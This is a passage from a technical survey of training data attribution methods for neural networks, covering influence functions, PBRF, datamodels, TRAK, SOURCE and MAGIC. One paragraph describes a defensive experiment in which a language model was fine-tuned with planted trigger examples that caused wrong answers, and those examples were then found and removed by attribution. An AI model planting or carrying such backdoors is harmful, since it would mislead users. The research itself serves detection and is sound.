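Influence explanations can also be unstable when the query changes slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that alterations to an image that people cannot see can change which training examples an influence function picks out, even though the predicted label stays the same.

The 2021 test used Inception v3, the image network from Koh and Liang's dog and fish experiment. The researchers retrained its last layer on 1,000 photographs to distinguish roses from sunflowers, and the retrained network classified 97.5% of validation images correctly. They then altered 200 test photographs, changing no pixel by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

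The gradient of the query's loss is the only factor in a training photograph's score that depends on the query's pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues worked out whether raising each of the query's pixels would raise or lower the scores of the three most influential training photographs. They then moved every pixel in the direction that lowered those scores.

After the change, on average two of the five most influential photographs were still among the top five, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case, the network correctly identified a sunflower with more confidence than before, but the most influential training photographs were now of pink and red roses. In another, the order almost reversed, so that the most helpful photographs became the most harmful.

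Random changes of about the same size did far less harm, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8. The difference is large because an image has so many pixels. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixel values, each with an equally small effect on a score. If every change pushes the score the same way, the total is 100,000 times the effect of one. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 316 (the square root of 100,000) times the effect of one.

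Ghorbani and colleagues did no leave-one-out retraining, so their experiment isn't evidence that the scores were wrong. They point out that explanations for two nearly identical inputs can differ and both be correct, because the network itself responds differently to each input. They had retrained only the last layer, which is a favourable case for influence functions. Actually removing training photographs may well have also identified sunflowers as influential for the original photograph and roses for the altered one. Nor does stability show that scores are accurate, since a method that returned the same five photographs for every query would be perfectly stable but useless for predicting the effects of retraining.

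The instability matters to anyone who uses the examples to explain a prediction. The scores apply only to one exact set of pixel values, so training photographs that explain why the network labeled one picture a sunflower may not explain the same label on similar pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues also see a security risk, since an attacker could change the explanation without changing the prediction, and users who check only the prediction wouldn't notice.

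Rankings can also change when the training data change. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) replaces each score with an interval guaranteed to contain the true influence for all training distributions within a chosen distance of the original. With the simplest way of measuring that distance, the method could not certify that any pair of training examples would keep its order. The order might still hold in practice, because the guarantee must cover the worst case. The paper therefore proposes a distance that accounts for how much the data vary in each direction.

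## What influence functions estimate in a neural network

The low correlations between influence estimates and retraining in the 2021 test could mean that the estimates were poor or that the retraining runs were too noisy to judge them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue for a third explanation, that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of leave-one-out retraining. They split the disagreement between the estimates and retraining into five parts, measured each, and defined a modified retraining problem whose solutions the estimates match.

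### Damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian

A neural network's Hessian often has no inverse. Koh and Liang used damping, which adds a small number $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal. This fixes the problem for flat directions by raising their curvature from 0 to $\lambda$.

A network can have strongly negative curvature when training stops before reaching a minimum, and damping can't repair this. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, report that the most negative curvature in their ResNet was about −5, while the regularisation they used was around 0.0001.

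Most researchers therefore also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian,

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^{\top}H_iJ_i$$

where $J_i$ contains the rates at which the network's outputs for example $i$ change with each parameter, and $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian has a further part, which comes from the curvature of the outputs themselves as the parameters change. The Gauss-Newton Hessian leaves that part out. The usual losses, such as squared error, are convex in the outputs, so for any direction $v$

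$$v^{\top}Gv=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_iv)^{\top}H_i(J_iv)\ge 0$$

Adding damping makes the curvature at least $\lambda$ in every direction, so $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse.

For example, suppose a network has one parameter and outputs $\theta^2$, the correct answer is 3, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta^2-3)^2$. At $\theta=0.5$ the second derivative of the loss is $4\theta^2+2(\theta^2-3)=1-5.5=-4.5$. Damping of 0.001 leaves it negative, so dividing by it reverses the direction of the estimated change. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the first term, which is 1. In a linear model the second term is zero because the outputs have no curvature, so the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian are the same.

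### From retraining to the estimate in five steps

A network that someone trains from random values without the example differs from the influence estimate in five ways.

The *warm-start gap* is the difference between the results of retraining from scratch without an example and continuing to train from the current parameters without it. Influence functions are local estimates, so they are closer to continued training. The two procedures can reach different parameters when a network has more parameters than examples, because its loss then usually has many minima. Suppose a model with parameters $a$ and $b$ predicts $a+b$ for one example, where the right answer is 6, and $a-b$ for a second, where the right answer is 2. Training on both gives $a=4$ and $b=2$. If the second example is removed, training from zero gives $a=b=3$, which predicts 0 for that example. Continued training from $a=4$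 and $b=2$ changes nothing, because the model already fits the first example, so the prediction for the second stays at 2.

The *proximity gap* comes from damping. Damping by $\lambda$ is equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the training objective, which keeps the new parameters near the old ones. For quadratic losses, stopping the continued training early has a similar effect.

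The *non-convergence gap* arises because training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so further training changes the network even if no training examples are removed. Basu and colleagues showed this in an ImageNet control experiment. Influence functions don't account for this change.

The *linearisation error* arises because the formula extends a slope as a straight line, as in the earlier example of the mean of four numbers. The *solver error* arises because LiSSA only approximates the product with the inverse matrix.

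All five steps are easy to compute for a dataset of one hundred copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 10. Full training would reach the mean, 4, but suppose training stopped at 3. The table shows the effect of removing one 10, with damping of 0.25.

| Procedure | Resulting parameter | Change from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 3.985 | +0.985 |
| Continue from 3 | 3.985 | +0.985 |
| Continue with the damping penalty | 3.788 | +0.788 |
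| Also remove the effect of unfinished training | 2.986 | −0.01403 |
| Linearise | 2.986 | −0.01400 |
| Solve with two rounds of LiSSA | 2.986 | −0.01422 |

Full training on all 400 numbers would end at 4, so the removal contributes only −0.015 to the +0.985 change, and the rest comes from training longer. The influence estimate of −0.014 is close to the effect of the removal but far from the total change that retraining produces.

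Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence terms "gaps" because each is a difference between the correct answers to two different questions. They use "error" only for the linearisation and solver terms, which make the calculation give an inaccurate answer to the question it addresses. The distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that the person using the estimate wants that question answered. All five terms are errors for someone who wants to know what retraining from scratch would produce.

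### The proximal Bregman response function

The new question is the one in the table's fourth row. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters where training stopped, $f(x_i,\theta)$ for the network's output on training example $i$, and $\varepsilon$ for the weight taken away from the example $z$, which is $1/n$ for a complete removal. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\bigl(f(x_i,\theta),f(x_i,\theta^s)\bigr)\;-\;\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

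The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$, and the third, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. The PBRF is therefore the network obtained by raising the loss on one example while changing the other predictions and the parameters as little as possible.

The $D_i$ in the first term is a Bregman divergence. With $L_i(y)$ for the loss on example $i$ when the output is $y$, and $y^s$ for the original output, it is

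$$D_i(y,y^s)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

This divergence is the height of the loss curve at $y$ above the curve's tangent at $y^s$. Suppose the right answer is 2, the network originally predicted 5, a new version predicts 6, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss rises from 4.5 to 8, while the tangent rises by only 3, so the divergence is 0.5. That is half the squared distance between 5 and 6, and it doesn't depend on the right answer. With squared error, the first term is therefore the ordinary training loss with the network's original predictions in place of the labels. The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

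The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the divergence and the damping penalty are never negative and are both zero at $\theta^s$. The trained parameters therefore minimize the objective when $\varepsilon=0$, even if training had not finished. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopts the PBRF because it therefore remains well defined for overparameterized networks that were not trained to a minimum.

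For the PBRF, the Gauss-Newton Hessian is exact. The part of the Hessian that it leaves out is multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, and every divergence has zero slope at $\theta^s$. In the network that outputs $\theta^2$, the divergence has a second derivative of exactly 1 at $\theta=0.5$. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which weights the data used to steer a model's internal activations, calls the damped Gauss-Newton score the exact influence for the PBRF. That is correct for a tiny change in an example's weight, but the linearisation error remains when the example is removed completely.

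### How large the gaps are

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts on models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer, a small language model trained on the Penn Treebank text collection. They trained each model on all its data and picked 20 training examples at random. For each example, they retrained from scratch, continued training, and solved the modified problems one after another. Each continuation ran for half as many passes over the data as the original training, and the run from scratch took one and a half times as many. They measured the size of each gap or error as the average distance between the outputs of two successive networks on the training data. The table shows some of the results.

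| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
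| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

A multilayer perceptron is a fully connected network, an autoencoder compresses images and reconstructs them, and AlexNet is a convolutional network. In logistic regression, all five parts vanish. In the networks, the gaps are generally far larger than the errors, though AlexNet's proximity gap, for example, is smaller than its solver error. The transformer's linearisation error is also not negligible, but it is much smaller than the transformer's gaps.

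They then compared the influence estimates with measured changes in the loss on test images, using a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, with the Spearman correlation in brackets.

| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | −0.55 (0.01) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.16 (−0.08) | 0.45 (−0.07) | 0.09 (−0.06) |
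| Continued training | 0.22 (0.35) | 0.32 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.58) | −0.28 (−0.51) | 0.02 (0.09) |
| PBRF | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.52) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.77) | 0.81 (0.76) |

For retraining from scratch, no Spearman correlation is above 0.12, while the Pearson correlations with the PBRF are between 0.81 and 0.99. The −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron should be treated with some caution, because an appendix to the same paper gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. With either number, the estimates fail to predict the results of retraining.

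A fairer test might show a smaller gap between how well the estimates match the PBRF and how well they match retraining. The removed examples were chosen at random, so noise between training runs could easily hide their effects. Minimising the PBRF objective has little of this noise, because it starts at a point where the penalty for every training example is already at its minimum, and the order in which training visits the examples barely matters. The PBRF also uses the same $\lambda$ as the influence estimate. A high correlation with the PBRF is good evidence that the formula and LiSSA work as intended, but the PBRF is much easier to predict than the result of retraining.

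Bae and colleagues also varied the conditions that Basu and colleagues had blamed for the failures, using a multilayer perceptron on MNIST. More weight decay reduced all five parts, in agreement with the 2021 test. Depth, varied from 1 to 15 layers, had no strong relationship with any of them, whereas the 2021 test had found a strong effect. The study measured distances between outputs instead of rank correlations, so it is not an exact replication. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so a user who tunes $\lambda$ for numerical stability also changes the quantity being estimated. Removing 10% to 90% of the data instead of one example sharply increased the linearisation error.

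### Is the PBRF the question that users ask?

A borrower who wants a record deleted, or a writer who suspects that a model learned from their book, wants to know what the model would have been without that data. The PBRF instead starts from a model already trained on the data and holds its other predictions in place. In the model with parameters 4 and 2, the loss on the second example is zero, and so is its gradient. Both the influence formula and the PBRF therefore give no change, but a model trained without that example from the start predicts 0 for it instead of 2. The score of zero means that the finished model is not sensitive to the example, although the model's answer is correct only because it was trained on that example.

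Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, call these two ideas sensitivity and contribution. They argue that sensitivity is the right goal for someone who has only the finished model, as with most downloaded models, because that person can't go back and train it differently. But they reject the PBRF as the standard, arguing that its unusual objective was tailored to resemble influence functions. They propose continuing ordinary training twice, with and without the example, and averaging the difference between the results over many random orders of the data.

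Bae and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this subtraction on four datasets. They continued training with and without the example, then added the difference between the two sets of parameters to the original network. This gave a higher Pearson correlation with the influence estimates than plain continued training did. The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.52 on concrete data, from 0.44 to 0.92 on energy use, from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST. Much of the disagreement with continued training therefore came from the extra training, whose effect users don't want to measure.

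A constant shift doesn't affect a correlation, but extra training can also change how the removals rank. In the example with 400 numbers, the parameter is 3 in the stopped model and 4 in the fully trained one. Removing a 10 lowers the parameter in both, which raises the loss on a query at 3.5 in the stopped model and reduces it in the fully trained one. An estimate made at 3 would therefore rank the removals in the reverse of the order that retraining gives.

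The larger comparison by Wei and colleagues is less favourable to influence functions. They measured further training for 50 or 100 training examples per dataset, with 100 random orders of the data, and compared the results with eight gradient-based methods. A simple product of gradients, without any Hessian, often matched the early part of further training best but became less accurate as training went on. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA agreed more stably with the measurements but never as closely as the simple product at its best. Agreement was much lower for an image network and a text model than for small networks trained on tables. So an estimate can match the PBRF and still predict ordinary further training poorly, even after the noise has been averaged out.

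Schioppa and colleagues explain why the agreement should fade. They prove that, even without convexity, the altered loss has a stationary point (where its gradient is zero) near the original one, but retraining is not guaranteed to reach it. Two runs that differ only slightly in the weight of some examples can drift apart exponentially during training, and the runs they measured did so. They then lowered the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples, with the data in the same order in every run. For BERT, a language model adapted to classify film reviews, the influence scores predicted the changes in loss well after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For a ResNet, the correlation started lower and also declined. The PBRF stays close to the influence estimate because its penalties prevent the drift that occurs in real training.

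*Distributional Training Data Attribution* defends influence functions without relying on the PBRF. It shows, without assuming convexity, that they are a limiting case of methods that differentiate through the steps of training. The target is how a change to the dataset shifts the distribution of models that repeated training would produce, which is much closer to the borrower's question. This is a mathematical motivation, so users of a particular network would still need evidence that the limit describes their training.

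The other reply to the objection, from Bae and colleagues, is that people mostly use influence functions to find influential or mislabelled examples, which doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a subset of MNIST and ranked all the images by self-influence. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF's ranking found over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions gave similar results. The reply is convincing for mislabelled data, since a person checks each suspect and the ranking only has to save time. But the experiment compared these rankings only with random checking, so it doesn't show that the PBRF is better than a simpler ranking, such as by highest loss.

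The argument is circular if "influential" examples are those that are influential according to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), since finding them then requires no retraining by definition. If "influential" means that the model would be different without those examples, the relevant evidence is how well influence estimates correlate with the results of retraining, and those correlations are low.

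Success at finding wrong labels also doesn't show that a method estimates the right quantity. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of them with wrong labels. They ranked the photographs by how much each was estimated to harm the network's performance on a trusted set of correctly labelled images. The table gives the share of the top-ranked 10% that had wrong labels. TracIn multiplies gradients from several points in training and doesn't invert a matrix. The logit is the network's raw score for the correct class, and the margin is the difference between that score and the highest score for any other class.

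| Method | Harm measured by loss | By logit | By margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |
| Random choice | 20% | – | – |

When Li and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples ranked most harmful and retrained, test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points with TracIn using the logit to measure harm, and by 2.2 with LiSSA using the margin. TracIn gave the best result, although it does not estimate the PBRF. The measure of harm mattered at least as much as the choice between TracIn and LiSSA.

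They also computed the effects exactly for a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, to check whether different questions give different rankings even without approximation error. The ranking by complete removal diverged from the rankings by extra weight as they increased that weight. The ranking from the inverse Hessian was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from a single training step on each example. Two attribution methods can therefore rank examples differently without either being wrong.

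Recent papers, including *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) and *Under the Influence* (2026), still introduce influence functions through the removal question. A user who wants to answer that question has to test the removal itself. Li and colleagues did so with Qwen3-8B, a language model they fine-tuned on science questions after planting examples in which a trigger led to a wrong answer. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. After they removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest for the answer's logit, the trigger worked about 5% of the time, and accuracy on clean questions hardly changed.

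## Predicting models retrained on random subsets of the data

Li and colleagues could measure the effect of removing data because they removed a tenth of it at once. Removing a single example from a large training set often changes a prediction by less than the chance difference between two training runs, which makes the failures in the 2021 test hard to interpret. Other researchers now test bigger changes by training many models, each on a random part of the data, often half of it, and checking whether an attribution method can predict which of these models give a higher output for the query.

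Duplicates also get different effects under the new test. In the hospital data, leaving out one of two identical 70-year-olds lowered the prediction by one day, and leaving out the second as well lowered it by four more. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gave each an effect of one day. A random half of the data often contains only one of the two, so the average also includes the four-day effect of removing a copy when the other is already missing. If the remaining patients stay the same and the other copy is present half the time, a copy's average effect is two and a half days.

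### The linear datamodelling score by hand

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this test into a single number, the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Write $\tau_i$ for the score that a method gives training example $i$ for a query $q$. The method's prediction for a model trained on a subset $S'$ is the sum of the scores of the examples in it:

$$g(q,S')=\sum_{i\in S'}\tau_i$$

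The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual outputs of models trained on the subsets. Here a positive score must mean that including the example raises the output. The hospital's influence estimates gave the change after removal, so their signs must be flipped. The scores for the patients aged 30 to 70 are then −0.4, 0, −0.2, −1.0 and +1.6. The table applies them to five subsets of three patients each.

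| Ages in the training set | Sum of scores | Rank | Refitted prediction for the 80-year-old | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50 | −0.6 | 1 | 7.00 | 1 |
| 30, 60, 70 | 0.2 | 2 | 11.23 | 2 |
| 50, 60, 70 | 0.4 | 3 | 13.67 | 5 |
| 40, 60, 70 | 0.6 | 4 | 12.00 | 3 |
| 30, 40, 70 | 1.2 | 5 | 13.15 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 0, 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 6. For five items without ties, the Spearman correlation is

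$$1-\frac{6\times 6}{5\times(5^2-1)}=0.70$$

The same estimates had a Spearman correlation of 1 with leave-one-out retraining. They do worse here because a patient's effect depends on which other patients are in the data. The patients aged 50, 60 and 70 are close in age, so the oldest one's long stay makes the line fitted to them steep, and no sum of fixed scores can represent that. Like any rank correlation, the LDS also doesn't measure differences in scale, such as the sums in the table spanning 1.8 days while the refitted predictions span 6.7.

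For neural networks, Park and colleagues draw 100 random halves of the training set and train five networks on each. They average the five networks' outputs to reduce the noise from training, then compute the LDS for each of 2,000 queries and report the mean. The test therefore takes 500 training runs per dataset.

### Datamodels

The most direct way to do well on this test is to choose the scores that fit it best. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train networks on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, record each network's output $f(q;S_j)$ for the query, and search for the weights $\theta_i$ that minimise

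$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S_j}\theta_i-f(q;S_j)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

A linear regression predicts the retrained model's margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Its only inputs are which training examples were present. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on few training examples.

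Without the penalty, and with the weights constrained to sum to zero, fitting such a model to all ten possible subsets of three hospital patients gives weights of about −1.5, −0.9, −0.6, −1.5 and +4.5. These weights have an LDS of 0.90 on the five subsets in the table, but that score is inflated because the fit used those same subsets.

Ilyas and colleagues tested their predictions on new subsets. They trained 300,000 small ResNets on random halves of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 a day. The same networks can be reused for every query, because running a trained network on another image takes very little time. Fitting to all 300,000 networks without the penalty gave worse predictions than fitting to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen $\lambda$.

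On new random halves, the predicted and actual margins had a Pearson correlation above 0.99, with the actual margin averaged over 100 networks per subset. This correlation was computed over all the queries together. An easy photograph has a higher margin than a hard one whichever half the network trained on, so some of the correlation comes from differences between photographs. The paper reports that the strong relation also holds for individual photographs.

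The datamodels also predicted the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 chosen photographs from the full training set, although Ilyas and colleagues had fitted them only to random subsets of a fixed size. Predicted and actual effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, using datamodels fitted to random halves of the training set, and 0.90 on a set of satellite images, using random 75% subsets. For a fifth of the test photographs, the datamodels identified fewer than 40 training photographs whose removal should make networks misclassify that test photograph. The best competing method's lists needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the datamodels' lists for over 90% of the 300 test photographs tried.

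These results show that a network's output can depend on its training data in a predictable and nearly additive way, even though its loss is far from convex. However, a datamodel describes the average network that a training procedure produces, not any particular one. The datamodel's weights also depend on the size of the subsets used to fit it.

### TRAK

TRAK estimates similar scores from far fewer networks. It first replaces a trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. This approximation is a logistic regression whose inputs for each example are the gradients of the network's output with respect to each parameter. There are too many gradients to use directly, so TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix, which reduces them to a few thousand numbers per example while roughly preserving the dot products between examples.

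For a logistic regression, the Newton step gives a good estimate of the effect of removing an example. TRAK uses a simplified version,

$$\tau_i=\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi(q)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shrunken gradients for the query and the training example, $\Phi$ stacks those of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's correct label. An example that the network classifies with near certainty therefore gets a score near zero. The full Newton step also divides by a leverage term, the correction that made such a difference in Rubinstein and Hopkins's logistic regressions. Park and colleagues found that it hardly changed their scores and left it out.

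TRAK then repeats the calculation for several networks, each trained on a random half of the data. It averages the parts of the formula across networks and sets small scores to zero. With 100 independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.355. With 100 saved copies from only five training runs, it was 0.329, so a few complete runs are enough for most of the benefit. Stopping training early lowered the LDS more. In a version with shorter projected gradients, it was 0.100 after one pass over the data and 0.308 after 25.

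An LDS of 0.355 is a modest correlation, but the older estimates did worse. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's scores from 100 networks had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the datamodel weights, compared with 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. These correlations cover only training photographs with a non-zero datamodel weight.

Removing the training examples that TRAK scored highly also changed how a retrained model behaved. Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, then removed the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores for a given image-caption pair. After retraining, the similarity between that image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 most similar pairs lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs TracIn scored highest had no significant effect.

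The paper notes that TRAK's formula for a single network can also be derived as an influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. TRAK's advantage over older influence estimates therefore probably comes more from averaging over networks than from a different definition of influence.

### SOURCE

Influence functions use only the finished network. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that they therefore cannot separate the effects of pretraining examples from those of fine-tuning examples. Unrolled differentiation can separate them because it follows an example's effect through every training step.

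Suppose a model is trained with a learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of the steps. Removing one example from a step shifts the parameters slightly, and each later step multiplies the shift by $1-\eta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature in the direction of the shift. With $\eta=0.1$, 35% of the shift is left after ten steps if $\sigma=1$, and 99.9% is left if $\sigma=0.001$. Computing the shift exactly requires the parameters from every step, and in 2024 the largest network for which anyone had done this had about 300,000 parameters.

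Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, proposed a cheaper version called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Adding up the shifts from the $K$ steps of a segment then multiplies the gradient in each direction by

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}$$

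The table compares this factor with those of influence functions, for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature $\sigma$ | Influence function without damping, $1/\sigma$ | One segment of SOURCE | Influence function with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 |

In the flattest direction, the undamped formula gives a change of 1,000. The parameters would move that far if training converged, but a hundred steps can cover only about a hundredth of the distance. Damping of $1/(\eta K)$, here 0.1, gives nearly the right answer. Influence functions with this damping are thus roughly SOURCE with a single segment, and damping, which was first used to fix numerical problems, accounts for the limited length of training.

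With several segments, SOURCE also shrinks the effect of early examples according to the curvature in later segments. Bae and colleagues used three segments and six saved copies of the network. This setup takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC, the factored curvature matrix, but needs no retraining.

On tasks from tabular data to a 120-million-parameter language model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and a similarity measure in every comparison except CIFAR-10 with scores averaged over ten networks. Averaging greatly improved SOURCE, TRAK and influence functions. SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. For example, influence functions did worse than TracIn in networks trained for only three passes over partly corrupted data. SOURCE also did well on networks trained on one dataset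 and then another, when scoring examples from the first.

### MAGIC

SOURCE only approximates exact unrolling. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) shows how well an exact calculation does by differentiating through the whole of training, for models of up to two billion parameters.

Ilyas and Engstrom also change what is being predicted. When training is random, a better method can remove only part of the prediction error. The rest comes from variation between runs, which no method can predict from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate this variation by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then predict how this particular network would have turned out if some examples had been missing, rather than how a new network would turn out on average.

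MAGIC works backwards through the training steps from the finished network. At each step, it calculates how much the query's loss depends on the current parameters and multiplies this by the effect of each example in the batch on the parameter update. Summing an example's products over all steps gives the exact rate at which the loss changes with that example's weight. MAGIC stores only a few intermediate states of the run and recomputes the others.

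With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, whereas those of the other two were wrong by orders of magnitude. The correlation fell as the removed share grew towards 20%, as expected of a linear extrapolation.

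The comparison favours MAGIC because MAGIC uses the exact run that produced the network, while TRAK aims to predict the average over runs. An LDS of 0.25 for removing 1% of the data from a fixed run is also not comparable with TRAK's 0.355 for training on random halves of the data.

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the network. One CIFAR-10 query takes 15 minutes on a single processor, but all 10,000 test photographs would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the result gradually. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth and have to be modified first. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

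### Two runs on the same data

Fixing the order of the data makes it possible to answer a question about one network, but the answer may partly reflect that particular order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* instead treats the trained network as a random draw from all the networks that the same data could produce. The effect of an example is then the difference between two distributions of outputs.

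A training example can change the distribution of a model's outputs without changing their average. Suppose every network trained with a certain photograph gives "fox" a probability of 0.5 for some query, while without the photograph half the networks give 0 and half give 1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the outputs vary across networks only when the photograph is left out. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far the outputs would have to move on average to turn one into the other, is 0.5.

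The paper found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but sharply increased the spread between runs. On MNIST, the paper's method identified images that affected the variance much more than the mean, and retraining without them confirmed the effect. A leave-one-out test that compares averages would miss such examples.

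The estimates come from unrolled differentiation in the forward direction, which updates an example's effect alongside the parameters and so does not need to store earlier steps. The calculation must be repeated for each example or group to be removed, whereas MAGIC's backward calculation covers all the examples but for only one query.

### Errors in following the training run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined why methods that follow the training run still make mistakes. Instead of removing an example from the dataset, they leave it out of only one training step, replay the rest of the run, and compare the change in a validation loss with the estimate.

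They separate errors from misdescribing the training procedure, from approximations in the calculation, and from rounding and hardware, the last of which they found to be small. The most important error of the first kind concerned the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing formulas assumed plain stochastic gradient descent, but most modern networks train with AdamW, which carries over part of earlier gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW. The table gives the Spearman correlations between estimated and actual effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each network.

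| Network and data | Highest rate, old formula | Highest rate, AdamW formula | Lowest rate, old formula | Lowest rate, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

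The new formula was better in every case, but for the MNIST networks the learning rate mattered more. At the highest rate, the new formula increased the correlation for the convolutional network sixfold, but only to 0.09. Each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and the errors accumulate until the end of training, so estimates for examples used in the last steps were almost perfect at every rate.

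Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. On the MNIST networks, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A user could apply the formula to decide which scores to distrust, as leverage allows for linear models.

For choosing training data, the paper recommends looking only a few steps ahead instead of to the end of the run. On MNIST, the best number of steps to look ahead grew from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001. The largest model tested had about a billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether these numbers hold for larger models.

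The paper attributes the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. MAGIC also makes a straight-line approximation, but its predictions were almost exactly right when 1% of the data was removed. The difference may come from MAGIC's smoothed training, or from further shortcuts in the faster formulas, such as replacing each step's Hessian with products of gradients.

### How much of the 2021 failure was the test's fault

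Some of the methods' poor results were certainly due to the test itself. All the methods that Bae and colleagues compared, including SOURCE, had much lower correlations when the test removed a single example than when it removed larger groups, and we can learn little about any one method from a test that they all fail. Repeating the training runs and removing larger groups largely solves this problem, but TRAK's version of the test takes about 500 training runs per dataset.

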